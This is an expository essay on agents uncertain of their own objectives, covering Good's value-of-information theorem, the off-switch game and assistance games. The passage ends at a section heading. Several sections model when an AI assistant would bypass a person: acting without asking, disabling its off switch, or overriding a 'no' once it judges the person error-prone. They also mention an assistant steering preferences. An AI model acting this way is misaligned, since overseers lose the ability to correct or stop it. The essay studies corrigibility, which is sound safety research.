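# Do Agents Unsure of Their Own Objectives Behave Alike?

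## What it means to be unsure of one's own objective

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, usually takes an agent's goal as given and works out how the agent should act when it is unsure of the facts. An agent has objective uncertainty when it is also unsure which measure of good and bad outcomes it ought to maximize. Examples include a trustee who manages money for a child not yet born and a person who has to act while undecided between two moral theories. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want a machine to pursue. Some researchers would therefore have the machine treat its instructions as evidence about the goal.

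Some proofs suggest that agents unsure of their own objectives come to act alike, whichever objective they lean toward, by asking, waiting, or letting someone else decide. Other arguments suggest that they can just as easily act differently from one another. Much of the disagreement depends on what the agents can still learn and on what "alike" means.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a simple case devised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, can book its user, Alice, into an expensive hotel or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0 to Alice. The hotel is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, and Rob treats every value in that range as equally likely, so the booking is worth 10 on average. More facts about the hotel would not settle its value, because Rob could know the price, the view and the mattress and still not know what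 they are worth to Alice.

### Utilities, priors and policies

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that measures how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it. An expected utility maximizer picks an act with the highest expected utility. When an agent acts many times in a row, researchers mostly use a reward function, which scores each state the agent passes through. The agent then tries to make the total large, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy specifies, for every situation, the probability that the agent takes each available action.

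An agent with objective uncertainty has several candidate utility functions, u₁, u₂ and so on. Its prior over objectives is the probability it assigns to each candidate before it gathers evidence. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to machine learning, combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions. Rob's candidates are the possible values of the hotel, and Rob's prior is uniform from −40 to 60.

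One could object that this is ordinary uncertainty about a fact, since what Alice wants is a fact about Alice. Formally the objection is right, and it is useful. One can list "Alice values the hotel at 35" among the possible states of the world and give Rob the single fixed goal of serving whatever Alice values, and then every theorem about factual uncertainty applies. What sets objectives apart is the evidence. A fact about the hotel shows up in the hotel, whereas a fact about the objective shows up only in what people say and do, if it shows up at all. (Adding up utilities from rival candidates also presupposes that they share a common scale, which is a separate difficulty.)

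### How deep the uncertainty goes

Rob is very unsure of the objective, but the uncertainty is well-defined. Rob has a single prior, which includes the true objective and can be averaged over. Most of the theorems concern agents like this.

A harder case is an agent whose evidence does not warrant any single prior. If Rob has never met Alice, it has no clear reason to treat the values from −40 to 60 as equally likely rather than bunched around zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes how to model such a belief as a set of probability functions, called a credal set, which can be pictured as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. If three members put the average worth of the hotel at −5, 10 and 20, the booking has no single expected utility, and the members disagree on whether it beats doing nothing. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought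 that an agent may see its own state of mind perfectly clearly and still judge that the evidence supports no definite number, as the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* reports. People who plan for climate change or large infrastructure face something similar. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Only the disagreement over value concerns the objective, and it seldom occurs without at least one of the others.

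An agent is worst placed when the true objective is not among the candidates it considers. In an experiment from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, and forgets that the robot might meet lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant. Since the training environment had no lava, any score for lava would have produced the same good behavior there, so the robot remains uncertain how bad lava is. Although the designer overlooked lava, the robot's candidates include reward functions that penalize it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that one cannot expect the method to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They add that if the candidates could score terrain only by its red, green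 and blue values, probably none of them would represent the true reward well.

More evidence is little help to an agent whose list of candidate objectives omits the true one. Updating only shifts probability among the candidates already on the list, so the agent can grow steadily more confident in the least bad of its wrong answers.

### The agent's doubt and the observer's

A distribution over goals can also describe an onlooker's uncertainty about an agent whose goal is fixed. Suppose a factory builds assistants, half of which aim to book expensive hotels and half cheap ones. A customer who opens the box doesn't know which kind is inside, but the assistant is sure of its goal and has no reason to ask about it.

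The best-known claim about how agents with varied goals behave is of this second sort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediary goals, because these are useful for almost anything. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The agents it describes know what they want. J. Dmitri Gallow, who examined the thesis using decision theory, makes this explicit by defining a "bias" toward a choice as only a fact about how probable it is that an agent with randomly sampled desires makes that choice. The sampling represents the theorist's ignorance of the agent's desires, which the agent does not share.

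A population of agents with fixed goals and a single agent unsure of its own goal are easy to confuse because the same distribution over goals can describe both, but they call for different calculations. To predict the population, one finds the best policy for each goal and then averages over the goals. The unsure agent has to average over the goals first and then find the one policy that does best on that average.

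### Three things "converge" can mean

Agents can end up acting the same way. For example, two assistants with different hunches about Alice might both send her the same question, or both book the same room.

Agents can also converge on a kind of act while serving different ends. An assistant to Alice and an assistant to Bob may each ask before booking, and then one books a palace and the other a hostel. Bostrom's thesis is about convergence in this sense, and so are most claims that uncertain agents "keep their options open". This kind of convergence is a weaker result than it sounds, because two agents that both stockpile money for their own purposes behave alike but may well be rivals.

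The third possibility is that agents start with different priors but end up pursuing the same objective as they learn from evidence. In statistics, people with different priors often come to agree as shared data accumulate. This gives some reason to expect the same of agents, but with objectives there are two obstacles.

What an agent learns about its objective may depend on whom it asks. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent in a small grid world does not know whether its correct career is banker or doctor, and gives each a probability of one half. It can walk to its father or its mother, and the first parent it reaches tells it which reward function is correct. If the parents disagree, two copies of this agent with identical priors can end up with different objectives only because they reached different parents first.

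The other obstacle is that a person's behavior does not reveal what they want unless one assumes something about how their wants lead to behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that for any observed behavior and any reward function, some way of planning would turn that reward function into that behavior. Suppose Alice books the expensive hotel herself. An assistant that assumes she chooses well will infer that she likes it, while one that assumes she is easily swayed by advertising may infer that she does not. Watching her book it a hundred more times would not settle the disagreement. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Supervised Reward Inference* and try to get around it by training a system on examples of behavior for which the true reward is already known. This works only as long as new behavior comes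 from the same source as the examples.

### An agent that can never learn more

Uncertainty about its objective does not always change how an agent behaves. An agent that has a prior over objectives and no prospect of learning more behaves exactly like one certain that its objective is the average of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, call this well known, and Schwarzer and colleagues prove a general form of it that they adapt from Ramachandran and Amir.

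With finitely many possibilities the proof takes a line. Let h stand for a complete history, everything that happens from start to finish, and let P(h | π) be its probability if the agent follows policy π. The expected utility of π under the prior is

Σᵢ P(uᵢ) · Σₕ P(h | π) · uᵢ(h) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σᵢ P(uᵢ) · uᵢ(h) = Σₕ P(h | π) · ū(h),

where ū is the average utility function, which gives each history its mean score over the candidates. The middle step only changes the order of the sums. Since the two ends are equal for every policy, a policy that is best for the doubtful agent is also best for an agent sure of ū, and the other way round. (Schwarzer and colleagues need bounded rewards to make the same exchange when the sums are infinite.)

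The exchange is valid because P(h | π) is the same whichever candidate is true, so the history gives no evidence about the real objective. This no longer holds once Alice can answer a question, because histories in which she says "yes" are more probable if she likes the hotel, and the policy can respond to her answer. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives the averaging result as a limiting case. Its assistant learns nothing about the true reward function until a person fully reveals it at a random later time. As the expected time until then goes to infinity, the assistant can do no better than maximize the average reward.

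So a broad prior does not by itself change what an agent does. If Rob cannot consult Alice, it books the hotel, just as it would if it were certain that the hotel was worth 10 to her, even though there is a 40 percent chance that she would be better off without it.

Being unsure of their objectives also doesn't make agents with different leanings act alike. Suppose a donor has died and left money to either a hospital or a school, and no one can find out which. Funding the institution the donor had in mind is worth 1, and funding the other is worth 0. One executor gives the hospital a probability of 0.9 and the school 0.1, so she expects 0.9 from funding the hospital and 0.1 from funding the school, and she funds the hospital. A second executor, who is equally uncertain by any measure, reverses the probabilities and funds the school.

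Adding a compromise changes this only if the compromise is worth enough. If a divided gift is worth 0.6 whichever institution the donor meant, both executors ignore it, because each expects 0.9 from following the hunch. If it is worth 0.95, both divide the money, though an executor who was 99 percent sure would still follow the hunch. Agreement of this kind depends on the options available and how far the priors lean, not on the mere fact of being unsure.

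### Free information

Now suppose the donor's desk contains a sealed letter that names the institution. Each executor can open it without penalty, and each assigns an expected value of 1 to opening it and 0.9 to acting at once. Both open it and then do as the donor wished. The chance to learn led them to the same act and the same objective.

The general result behind this goes by the name of the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, though others had been there before him. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Suppose that an agent can either choose an act now, or first observe which of several results e₁, e₂ and so on occurs and then choose. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of act a now, and EU(a | eₖ) for its expected utility once the agent has learned eₖ. Good's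 theorem is the inequality

Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) ≥ maxₐ EU(a).

On the left is what the agent expects if it looks first, on the right what it expects if it does not.

A table shows why this holds. It has a row for each act and a column for each result, and each cell contains the probability of the result times the expected utility of the act given that result. An agent that chooses now gets the sum of one row, while an agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result and get the sum of the column maxima. No row can add up to more than that. For the first executor, the hospital's row is 0.9 and 0 and the school's is 0 and 0.1, so the best row adds up to 0.9 and the column maxima add up to 1. The two sums are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result, in which case the agent gains nothing by looking.

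Suppose that, in the hotel case, Rob learns what the hotel is worth to Alice before choosing. With probability 0.6 the value is positive, averaging 30 in those cases, and Rob books. Otherwise Rob does not book and gets 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking without knowing, so learning the value first is worth 8 to Rob. The hope that agents will share a policy of asking rests mostly on this step. The theorem applies to any prior, and any two agents that meet its conditions will agree that free information does no harm.

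The agreement weakens as soon as the executors have to pay to read the letter. The letter is worth 0.1 to each of them, the smaller of the probabilities each assigns to hospital and school. If a locksmith charges the equivalent of 0.2 to open the desk, neither pays, and they go back to doing opposite things. A third executor who thought hospital and school equally likely would have paid up to 0.5.

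Good's conditions are also stricter than they first seem. The agent must maximize expected utility as the statistician L. J. Savage formulated it, with probabilities over states of the world that the choice does not alter. Some other decision rules allow or even require an agent to refuse free information. The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalization and then choose the best act given its new probabilities. Conditionalization means that after learning e, the agent adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on e. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who has good reason not to look because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

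The theorem also requires that looking be free and leave the agent's options and their consequences unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Pruss (2026) shows that the condition needs careful wording. Requiring each option to have the same expected utility whether or not the agent looks would be too strict. Someone who peeks at a tossed coin and then bets on heads will almost surely win, while someone who bets on heads without peeking wins half the time, yet the theorem plainly ought to hold in this case. Pruss argues that the value of each bet, given how the coin actually landed, must be the same whether or not the agent looks.

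This condition may not hold when an agent tries to learn its objective from people. Asking Alice about the hotel may make her want it. Neth raises the possibility that Rob's proposal changes Alice's preferences, and even that Rob might have an incentive to steer them toward something easier to satisfy.

The theorem also covers cases that Good's version does not. People seldom state exactly what they want; they hesitate, hint and contradict themselves. Skyrms shows that the inequality still holds when evidence only shifts the agent's probabilities, even if the agent cannot put what it learned into words. The condition is that the agent now trusts the probabilities it will have later. For example, its current probability for a claim, conditional on its later giving that claim a probability of 0.7, must be 0.7.

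### Four candidates for shared conduct

Information gathering is the first behavior one might expect uncertain agents to share, and the one Good's theorem directly supports.

Option preservation is closely related. If an agent expects to learn its objective later without having to do anything to learn it, it does well to stay where it can still reach many goals. Turner and colleagues give the example of an Uber driver waiting for an order. The driver does not know the destination and cannot make the order come sooner, but may head for a spot from which they can quickly pick up a range of likely customers.

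Caution is harder to derive. Researchers use the term to mean avoiding acts that some candidate objective rates as terrible, even when the average favors them. The averaging result gives an expected utility maximizer no reason to do that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced this problem in the lava example. They note that if the robot had simply maximized expected reward, it would have ignored the uncertainty they had worked to give it. They therefore added a decision rule that made it plan for the worst case among reward functions sampled from its beliefs. That rule, rather than the uncertainty alone, made the robot avoid the lava. By their own account, it would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

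Deference means letting another party's decision settle what happens, even if that decision is to switch the agent off. Neth distinguishes this from gathering information, which it resembles. An assistant that has learned Alice's answer can still weigh it against its other beliefs and might book the hotel anyway, whereas an assistant that defers to her has given up that freedom. Good's theorem covers the assistant that listens and then chooses for itself, but not whether an uncertain agent would also hand over the choice. The simplest model built to answer that question is the off-switch game, in which a machine may act, shut itself down or let a person decide.

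## Proofs that an uncertain agent lets a person decide

The off-switch game belongs to a larger family of models, now called assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined an assistance game as one in which a person and a robot receive exactly the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The game begins with a random draw of a state of the world and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person sees θ, while the robot knows only the prior distribution from which it was drawn. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's choice, and receive a reward that depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

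The robot's goal of serving the person stays fixed, and only its belief about what she finds rewarding changes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

Because the person and the robot receive the same payoff, the person gains by teaching and the robot by learning, even though the rules mention neither. In one example, the person makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this to mean she favored paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands this as a sign of near-indifference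 makes 50 of each, worth 50. So doing a task as one would alone is not always the best way to show a robot what one wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the players lose nothing if the robot bases its actions only on the current state and its current belief about θ. If two such robots follow the same policy but act differently in the same state, they must hold different beliefs about the objective.

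Russell, a co-author of that paper, has built a general proposal for AI on these games. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he states it as three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Under the third principle, evidence about the objective keeps arriving while the machine works, so it can't simply average over the possible preferences. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says this evidence includes commands, permissions, inaction and even the artifacts people leave around. He also expects a machine built on these principles to generally defer when people try to control it, though the proof behind that expectation concerns a much smaller game.

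### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, the robot, Rob, moves first and has three options. Let U be the hotel's value to Alice, which she knows and Rob does not.

- Rob can book the hotel at once, which yields U. This option stands for any way of getting around Alice, including disabling the off switch.
- Rob can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Rob can propose the booking and wait. If Alice approves, Rob books and the result is U. If she switches Rob off, the result is 0.

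Setting the value of switching off to 0 loses no generality, since U can measure how much better or worse the booking is than switching off. Write π(U) for the probability that Alice lets the booking go ahead when it is worth U to her. Rob's incentive to defer is the expected value of proposing minus that of the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If Δ is positive, Rob proposes. If Δ is negative, Rob bypasses Alice by booking when E[U] is positive or switching itself off when E[U] is negative.

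Proposing has an advantage only if Alice's answer is linked to U. If she approved with a fixed probability p regardless of what the hotel was worth, proposing would be worth p·E[U]. That value always lies between 0 and E[U], so it never exceeds the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an off switch to lightning. An agent that regards shutdown as another random hazard has no reason to keep the switch available.

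### Why the incentive is never negative

Their first theorem assumes that Alice is rational, meaning she approves the booking if U is zero or more and rejects it otherwise, and that Rob knows this. The proof is short if one splits Rob's prior into its good and bad parts. Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected gain from the booking, counting as 0 every case Alice would dislike. Let L = E[max(−U, 0)] be the expected loss, counting as 0 every case she would like.

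Booking at once exposes Rob to both parts and is worth G − L. Switching off is worth 0. If Rob proposes, Alice lets all the good cases through and stops all the bad ones, so proposing is worth G. Therefore

Δ = G − max{G − L, 0} = min{L, G}.

G is what Rob gains from Alice's approval compared with switching off, and L is what it gains from her veto compared with booking at once. Neither can be negative, so Δ cannot be either. If Rob gives some probability to the hotel being good for Alice and some to its being bad, G and L are both above zero and proposing is strictly the best option.

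With Rob's prior from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8 (a 0.4 chance of a loss that averages 20). Proposing is therefore worth 18 and booking at once is worth 10, so Δ is 8. Rob would gain the same amount by learning the hotel's value for free and then choosing for itself. It loses nothing here by handing over the decision, because Alice approves in exactly the cases in which Rob would book if it knew U. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can treat deference as an instance of Good's theorem.

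The proof does not depend on the shape of the prior. The table gives four versions of Rob with different beliefs, and Neth works through the one whose beliefs range from −10 to 90.

| Rob's belief about U (uniform) | Best option without asking | Its value | Value of proposing | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 40 | switch off | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −40 to 60 | book | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | book | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
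| 0 to 100 | book | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If they couldn't ask Alice, the assistant in the top row would not book a room and the next two would. When she is available, all three propose the booking and get the same result, because her answer decides whether the room is booked. This convergence, in the strictest sense, holds for every prior that puts some weight on both sides of zero, however lopsided. Only the assistant in the last row, which has ruled out any harm, has nothing to gain by asking.

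Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ, the strength of the incentive, for normally distributed (bell-curve) beliefs. They find that it grows with the spread of the belief and shrinks quickly as the mean moves away from zero. If σ is the standard deviation of the belief, Δ is 0.40σ when the mean is zero, 0.083σ when the mean is one standard deviation from zero, and 0.0085σ when it is two. In the last case, Rob is about 98 percent sure what Alice will say. It still asks, but the gain is so small that almost any inconvenience would outweigh it.

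The game also involves only one possible act, but an assistant with a list of hotels has to decide which to propose. If it can make only one proposal, it will choose the hotel with the largest G. That favors hotels it is unsure about. The hotel with a value between −40 and 60 (G of 18) beats one that is certainly worth 15 to Alice, even though there is a 40 percent chance that she will reject it and end up with nothing. Assistants with different priors would all ask Alice, but they may propose different hotels.

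The theorem does not strictly need uncertainty about the objective. Suppose Rob knows Alice's tastes perfectly but doesn't know whether the hotel is next to a building site, and Alice does. The same proof applies, with U uncertain for a different reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot with exactly the right utility function might still lack some key fact that the person has. Rob needs to believe that Alice can tell better than it can whether the act is good. Being unsure of what she wants is one reason to believe this, and probably the most durable one, since a capable machine may come to know far more than she does about hotels.

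### The agent that is already sure

Now suppose that Rob is certain that the hotel is worth some particular amount u. If u is positive, booking yields u and proposing yields π(u)·u, so

Δ = −u·(1 − π(u)).

If u is negative, switching off yields 0 and proposing yields π(u)·u, so

Δ = u·π(u).

Both expressions are zero if Alice is sure to make the right choice and negative if there is any chance she won't. So an agent that is certain of its objective defers only to someone who never errs, and even then it is indifferent, because that person would do what the agent would have done anyway.

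This can seem sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But a car that was certain and wrong would reason the same way.

The off-switch theorem shows when wanting to serve a person well gives an agent a reason to defer to them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, list three other ways researchers have tried to make agents accept shutdown. A designer can give the agent a utility function that makes it indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer being off. Any of these agents could be certain of its objective and still not resist.

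### People who make mistakes

Most people are somewhere between the toddler and the perfectly rational Alice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them with the curve

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the person is, in the same units as utility. As β approaches 0 she stops making mistakes, and as it grows without limit she approves half of all proposals regardless of their merit. In between, her mistakes fall mostly where little is at stake. With β at 10, Alice approves a hotel worth 5 to her 62 percent of the time and a hotel worth 40 about 98 percent of the time.

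Putting this Alice into the hotel example gives the following values of Δ.

| Alice's β | Δ if Rob believes −40 to 60 | Δ if Rob believes −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 3.7 | −2.8 |
| 50 | −0.6 | −9.4 |

At β = 10, the more doubtful assistant proposes the hotel and the other books it, although both face the same Alice and know exactly how error-prone she is. The more doubtful assistant also starts to bypass her somewhere between β = 40 and β = 50. For any level of error above zero, some prior is narrow enough that an agent holding it will bypass her. So agents agree across all priors only when the person makes no mistakes. With ordinary people, they agree only if their doubts are large enough relative to human error.

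The second theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* makes this trade-off exact for a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It relies on a standard identity for such distributions, E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)], where f′ is the slope of f. Applied to π, the identity gives the value of proposing as μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the value of the best option without asking leaves

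Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where C is the event that Alice corrects Rob, meaning that she overrules what it would have done on its own. If μ is positive, a correction is a veto. If μ is negative, it is an approval.

The term |μ|·Pr(C) is what Rob would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The other term offsets this loss to the extent that corrections are not random. It depends on the slope π′, which measures how much more readily Alice approves as the hotel gets better for her. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to approve the wrong things, Rob never defers. If the average slope is positive and μ is zero, Rob defers however error-prone she is, because it expects to lose nothing from random corrections. If σ shrinks while μ and β stay fixed, the offsetting term vanishes and Rob acts without deferring.

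In a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot delivers the most value when it is exactly as unsure as the evidence warrants. A designer builds the robot for an unknown customer, and the robot gets one noisy hint about her preferences. Making the robot treat the hint as less reliable than it is raises Δ but, past a point, lowers the value the robot delivers. An overly doubtful robot defers readily but can no longer identify what to propose. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a concern for systems that do complicated work.

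### How reliable the person has to be

The curve for human error and the normally distributed belief are convenient rather than realistic, and Wängberg and colleagues try to avoid them. They treat an error-prone person as a rational player whose utility function is uncertain. She maximizes u with some probability, and otherwise maximizes −u. Because she has only two options, her only possible error is to choose the worse one, so this model can represent any probability of error.

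In their analysis, the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. Proposing the act is better than acting at once if the bad acts she would stop outweigh the good acts she would block. It is better than switching off if the good acts she would approve outweigh the bad acts she would allow.

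If she has the same probability q of being right in both cases, the two conditions combine into a simple threshold. The robot has no reason to bypass her as long as

q ≥ max(G, L) / (G + L).

Rob with a prior from −40 to 60 defers only if Alice is right at least 18/26 of the time, or about 69 percent. For the confident Rob with a prior from −10 to 90, the threshold is 40.5/41, or nearly 99 percent. An agent whose expected gains and losses are equal would defer to anyone who is right at least half the time, while an agent that is certain would defer only to someone who is never wrong. Differences in prior that have no effect when the person is infallible therefore change how reliable a fallible person must be before the agent defers.

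Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a complete characterization for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality. Their formula multiplies the probability of a correct decision by the average worth of the act. This is valid only if, among good acts and among bad ones, Alice's chance of error is unrelated to how much is at stake. The Alice with β = 10 doesn't meet this condition, because she errs mainly over hotels she hardly cares about. With her average accuracy, the formula gives proposing a value of 14.6, but the true value in the hotel example is 16.5. When people are more careful about decisions that matter more, five numbers are not enough, and the formula understates the case for deferring to them.

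### Learning from a person's past choices

In the models so far, Rob's belief about U is given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, criticize Wängberg and colleagues for this, because under Russell's third principle the robot learns what people want from what they do. They also find it unrealistic for a person to sometimes minimize her own utility.

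They recast the problem as a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, who then acts. The message is a record of the person's past choices between pairs of options. The robot uses this record to estimate her utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that produces a best guess for each option and a measure of how uncertain that guess is. When the robot has a new option to recommend, it can put that option into effect, keep the status quo, or defer to her. If it defers, she compares the two options with random noise added to each, so she is most likely to err when they are close in value.

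Their theorem has four cases.

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Person fully rational | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| Person boundedly rational | deferring is never optimal | deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least that of the alternatives |

The top row repeats the off-switch theorem in a setting where the robot has to learn. The bottom row gives the main conclusion, which is that if people make mistakes, a robot of this kind stays under human supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what they want. That uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, since in the last case the robot may or may not defer, depending on the numbers. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they replace the noise in the person's choices with an inability to tell two options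 apart if their values differ by less than some threshold. The theorem first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

Benavoli and colleagues take this as a reason not to build assistants that learn preferences with a model that gives only a single best estimate, such as an ordinary neural network. A robot with such a model acts as if it were certain, even if its estimate is poor. To check this, they ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot used one of four methods to estimate the utility function from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it used a single best estimate. The other three methods all kept some measure of uncertainty, and the robot's decisions differed little among them. The advice is sound for robots that calculate expected utility in this way, but it does not show that uncertainty is the only way to keep robots under supervision, since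 Wängberg and colleagues list other designs.

They also consider communication that has a cost. A robot that is certain then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because the cost turns the tie in the top left of the table into a loss. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects to gain more from her decision than the question costs. In the hotel example, if a question costs Alice the equivalent of 1, the confident Rob, whose Δ is 0.5, books without asking, while the more doubtful Rob still asks. The researchers advise a person who wants to keep her supervisory role not to penalize the robot for sending her messages.

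All these games also assume that the robot knows what the person's "yes" means. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its version, a person and an assistant play repeatedly, with no common language at the start. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action and responds. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for such games: over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee covers how much reward the two players collect,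 not whether the assistant defers. Still, the results suggest that working out what a person means can be harder than deciding whether to defer to her.

### Assumptions behind the off-switch theorem

The proof that Δ is never negative takes only a few lines because the model settles a good deal in advance.

- Rob's payoff is Alice's utility. A robot with some other goal has no reason to value her veto as such. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents with settled goals, rather than uncertain ones, are the normal case in practice, and acknowledges that there are rival conjectures.
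- Rob has a single prior over U and maximizes expected utility. For Δ to be strictly positive, the prior must also allow both that the act is good for Alice and that it is bad.
- Alice knows whether U is positive and decides accordingly. More exactly, Rob has to believe this about her, because Δ is an expectation calculated from Rob's beliefs.
- Rob receives her decision exactly as she made it, with no chance of mistaking a "no" for a "yes".
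- Asking is free. It takes no time that matters, costs Alice no effort, and does not change what the hotel is worth to her.
- Her decision is the only further evidence about U that Rob can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues single this out as an important limitation. If there were another source, Rob might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.
- There is one person, one proposed act and one round of play, so Rob never has to weigh one person's wishes against another's or consider how today's answer will affect tomorrow's choices.

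## Models in which an uncertain agent does not defer

Researchers have since dropped the off-switch theorem's other assumptions one at a time, while keeping the agent unsure of its objective, and found that it often no longer defers.

All but one of these models still assume that the agent is trying to maximize the person's utility. Building such an agent is a difficult open problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out. That paper proposes a way to alter any goal so that an agent accepts updates to it.

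### Misleading answers

Neth uses the confident version of Rob, whose prior runs from −10 to 90, and changes only Alice's reliability. With probability ε, her answer is the opposite of what she wants.

Booking at once is worth 40. The hotel is good for Alice with probability 0.9, and is then worth 45 on average. It is bad for her with probability 0.1, and then costs her 5 on average. If Rob proposes the booking, it goes ahead when she wants it and answers correctly, and also when she doesn't want it and answers wrongly. So proposing is worth

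0.9(1 − ε)·45 − 0.1ε·5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Proposing is worth more to Rob than booking without asking, which is worth 40, only if ε, the probability that Alice misleads him, is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. If she misleads him 2 percent of the time, proposing is worth 39.68, so Rob books without asking.

The threshold matches the 99 percent reliability that Wängberg and colleagues' formula requires for the same prior. Neth explains why errors of this size are hard to rule out. Rob might mishear Alice over a bad line, which engineers could perhaps fix, but she might also lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Strategic lying, one of the possibilities Neth raises, is less of a concern in an assistance game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves that a person whose payoff the robot shares does best to report her preferences honestly. This result does not rule out mishearing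 or self-deception.

Neth doubts that it is feasible or wise to restore deference by making Rob believe that Alice never misleads, because an agent with that belief would do badly at any task that requires understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. A true error rate far below 1 percent doesn't help much either. If Rob's prior runs from −1 to 99, an error rate of about one in ten thousand is enough to end deference.

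None of this conflicts with Good's theorem, which covers an agent that listens to an answer but remains free to act against it. An agent that defers can't book after hearing a "no".

Suppose ε is 2 percent and Rob may listen to Alice and then choose for itself. She says "no". Either she dislikes the hotel and answered correctly, which had probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, or she likes it and answered wrongly, which had probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. So there is still about a 16 percent chance that she likes it. Rob expects to gain 45 if she does and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, and Rob books despite her objection. It would also have booked if she had said "yes". Listening is therefore worth 40, the same as not listening, while deferring is worth 39.68 because Rob must then obey a "no" even though booking has a positive expected value.

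Booking after a "no" has positive expected value exactly when ε is above 1.2 percent, so Rob stops deferring at the same threshold where a "no" stops changing its decision. Above that threshold, free information still does no harm, but only because Rob ignores it. Neth calls this kind of incentive to listen "cold comfort".

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies a robot that aims to preserve people's ability to reach their goals, rather than to serve one unknown utility function. In a toy model, the robot can ask a person to confirm a command several times. As the person's error rate rises, the robot first asks more often, then less often because the person becomes more likely to fail to confirm a correct command.

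### Private information

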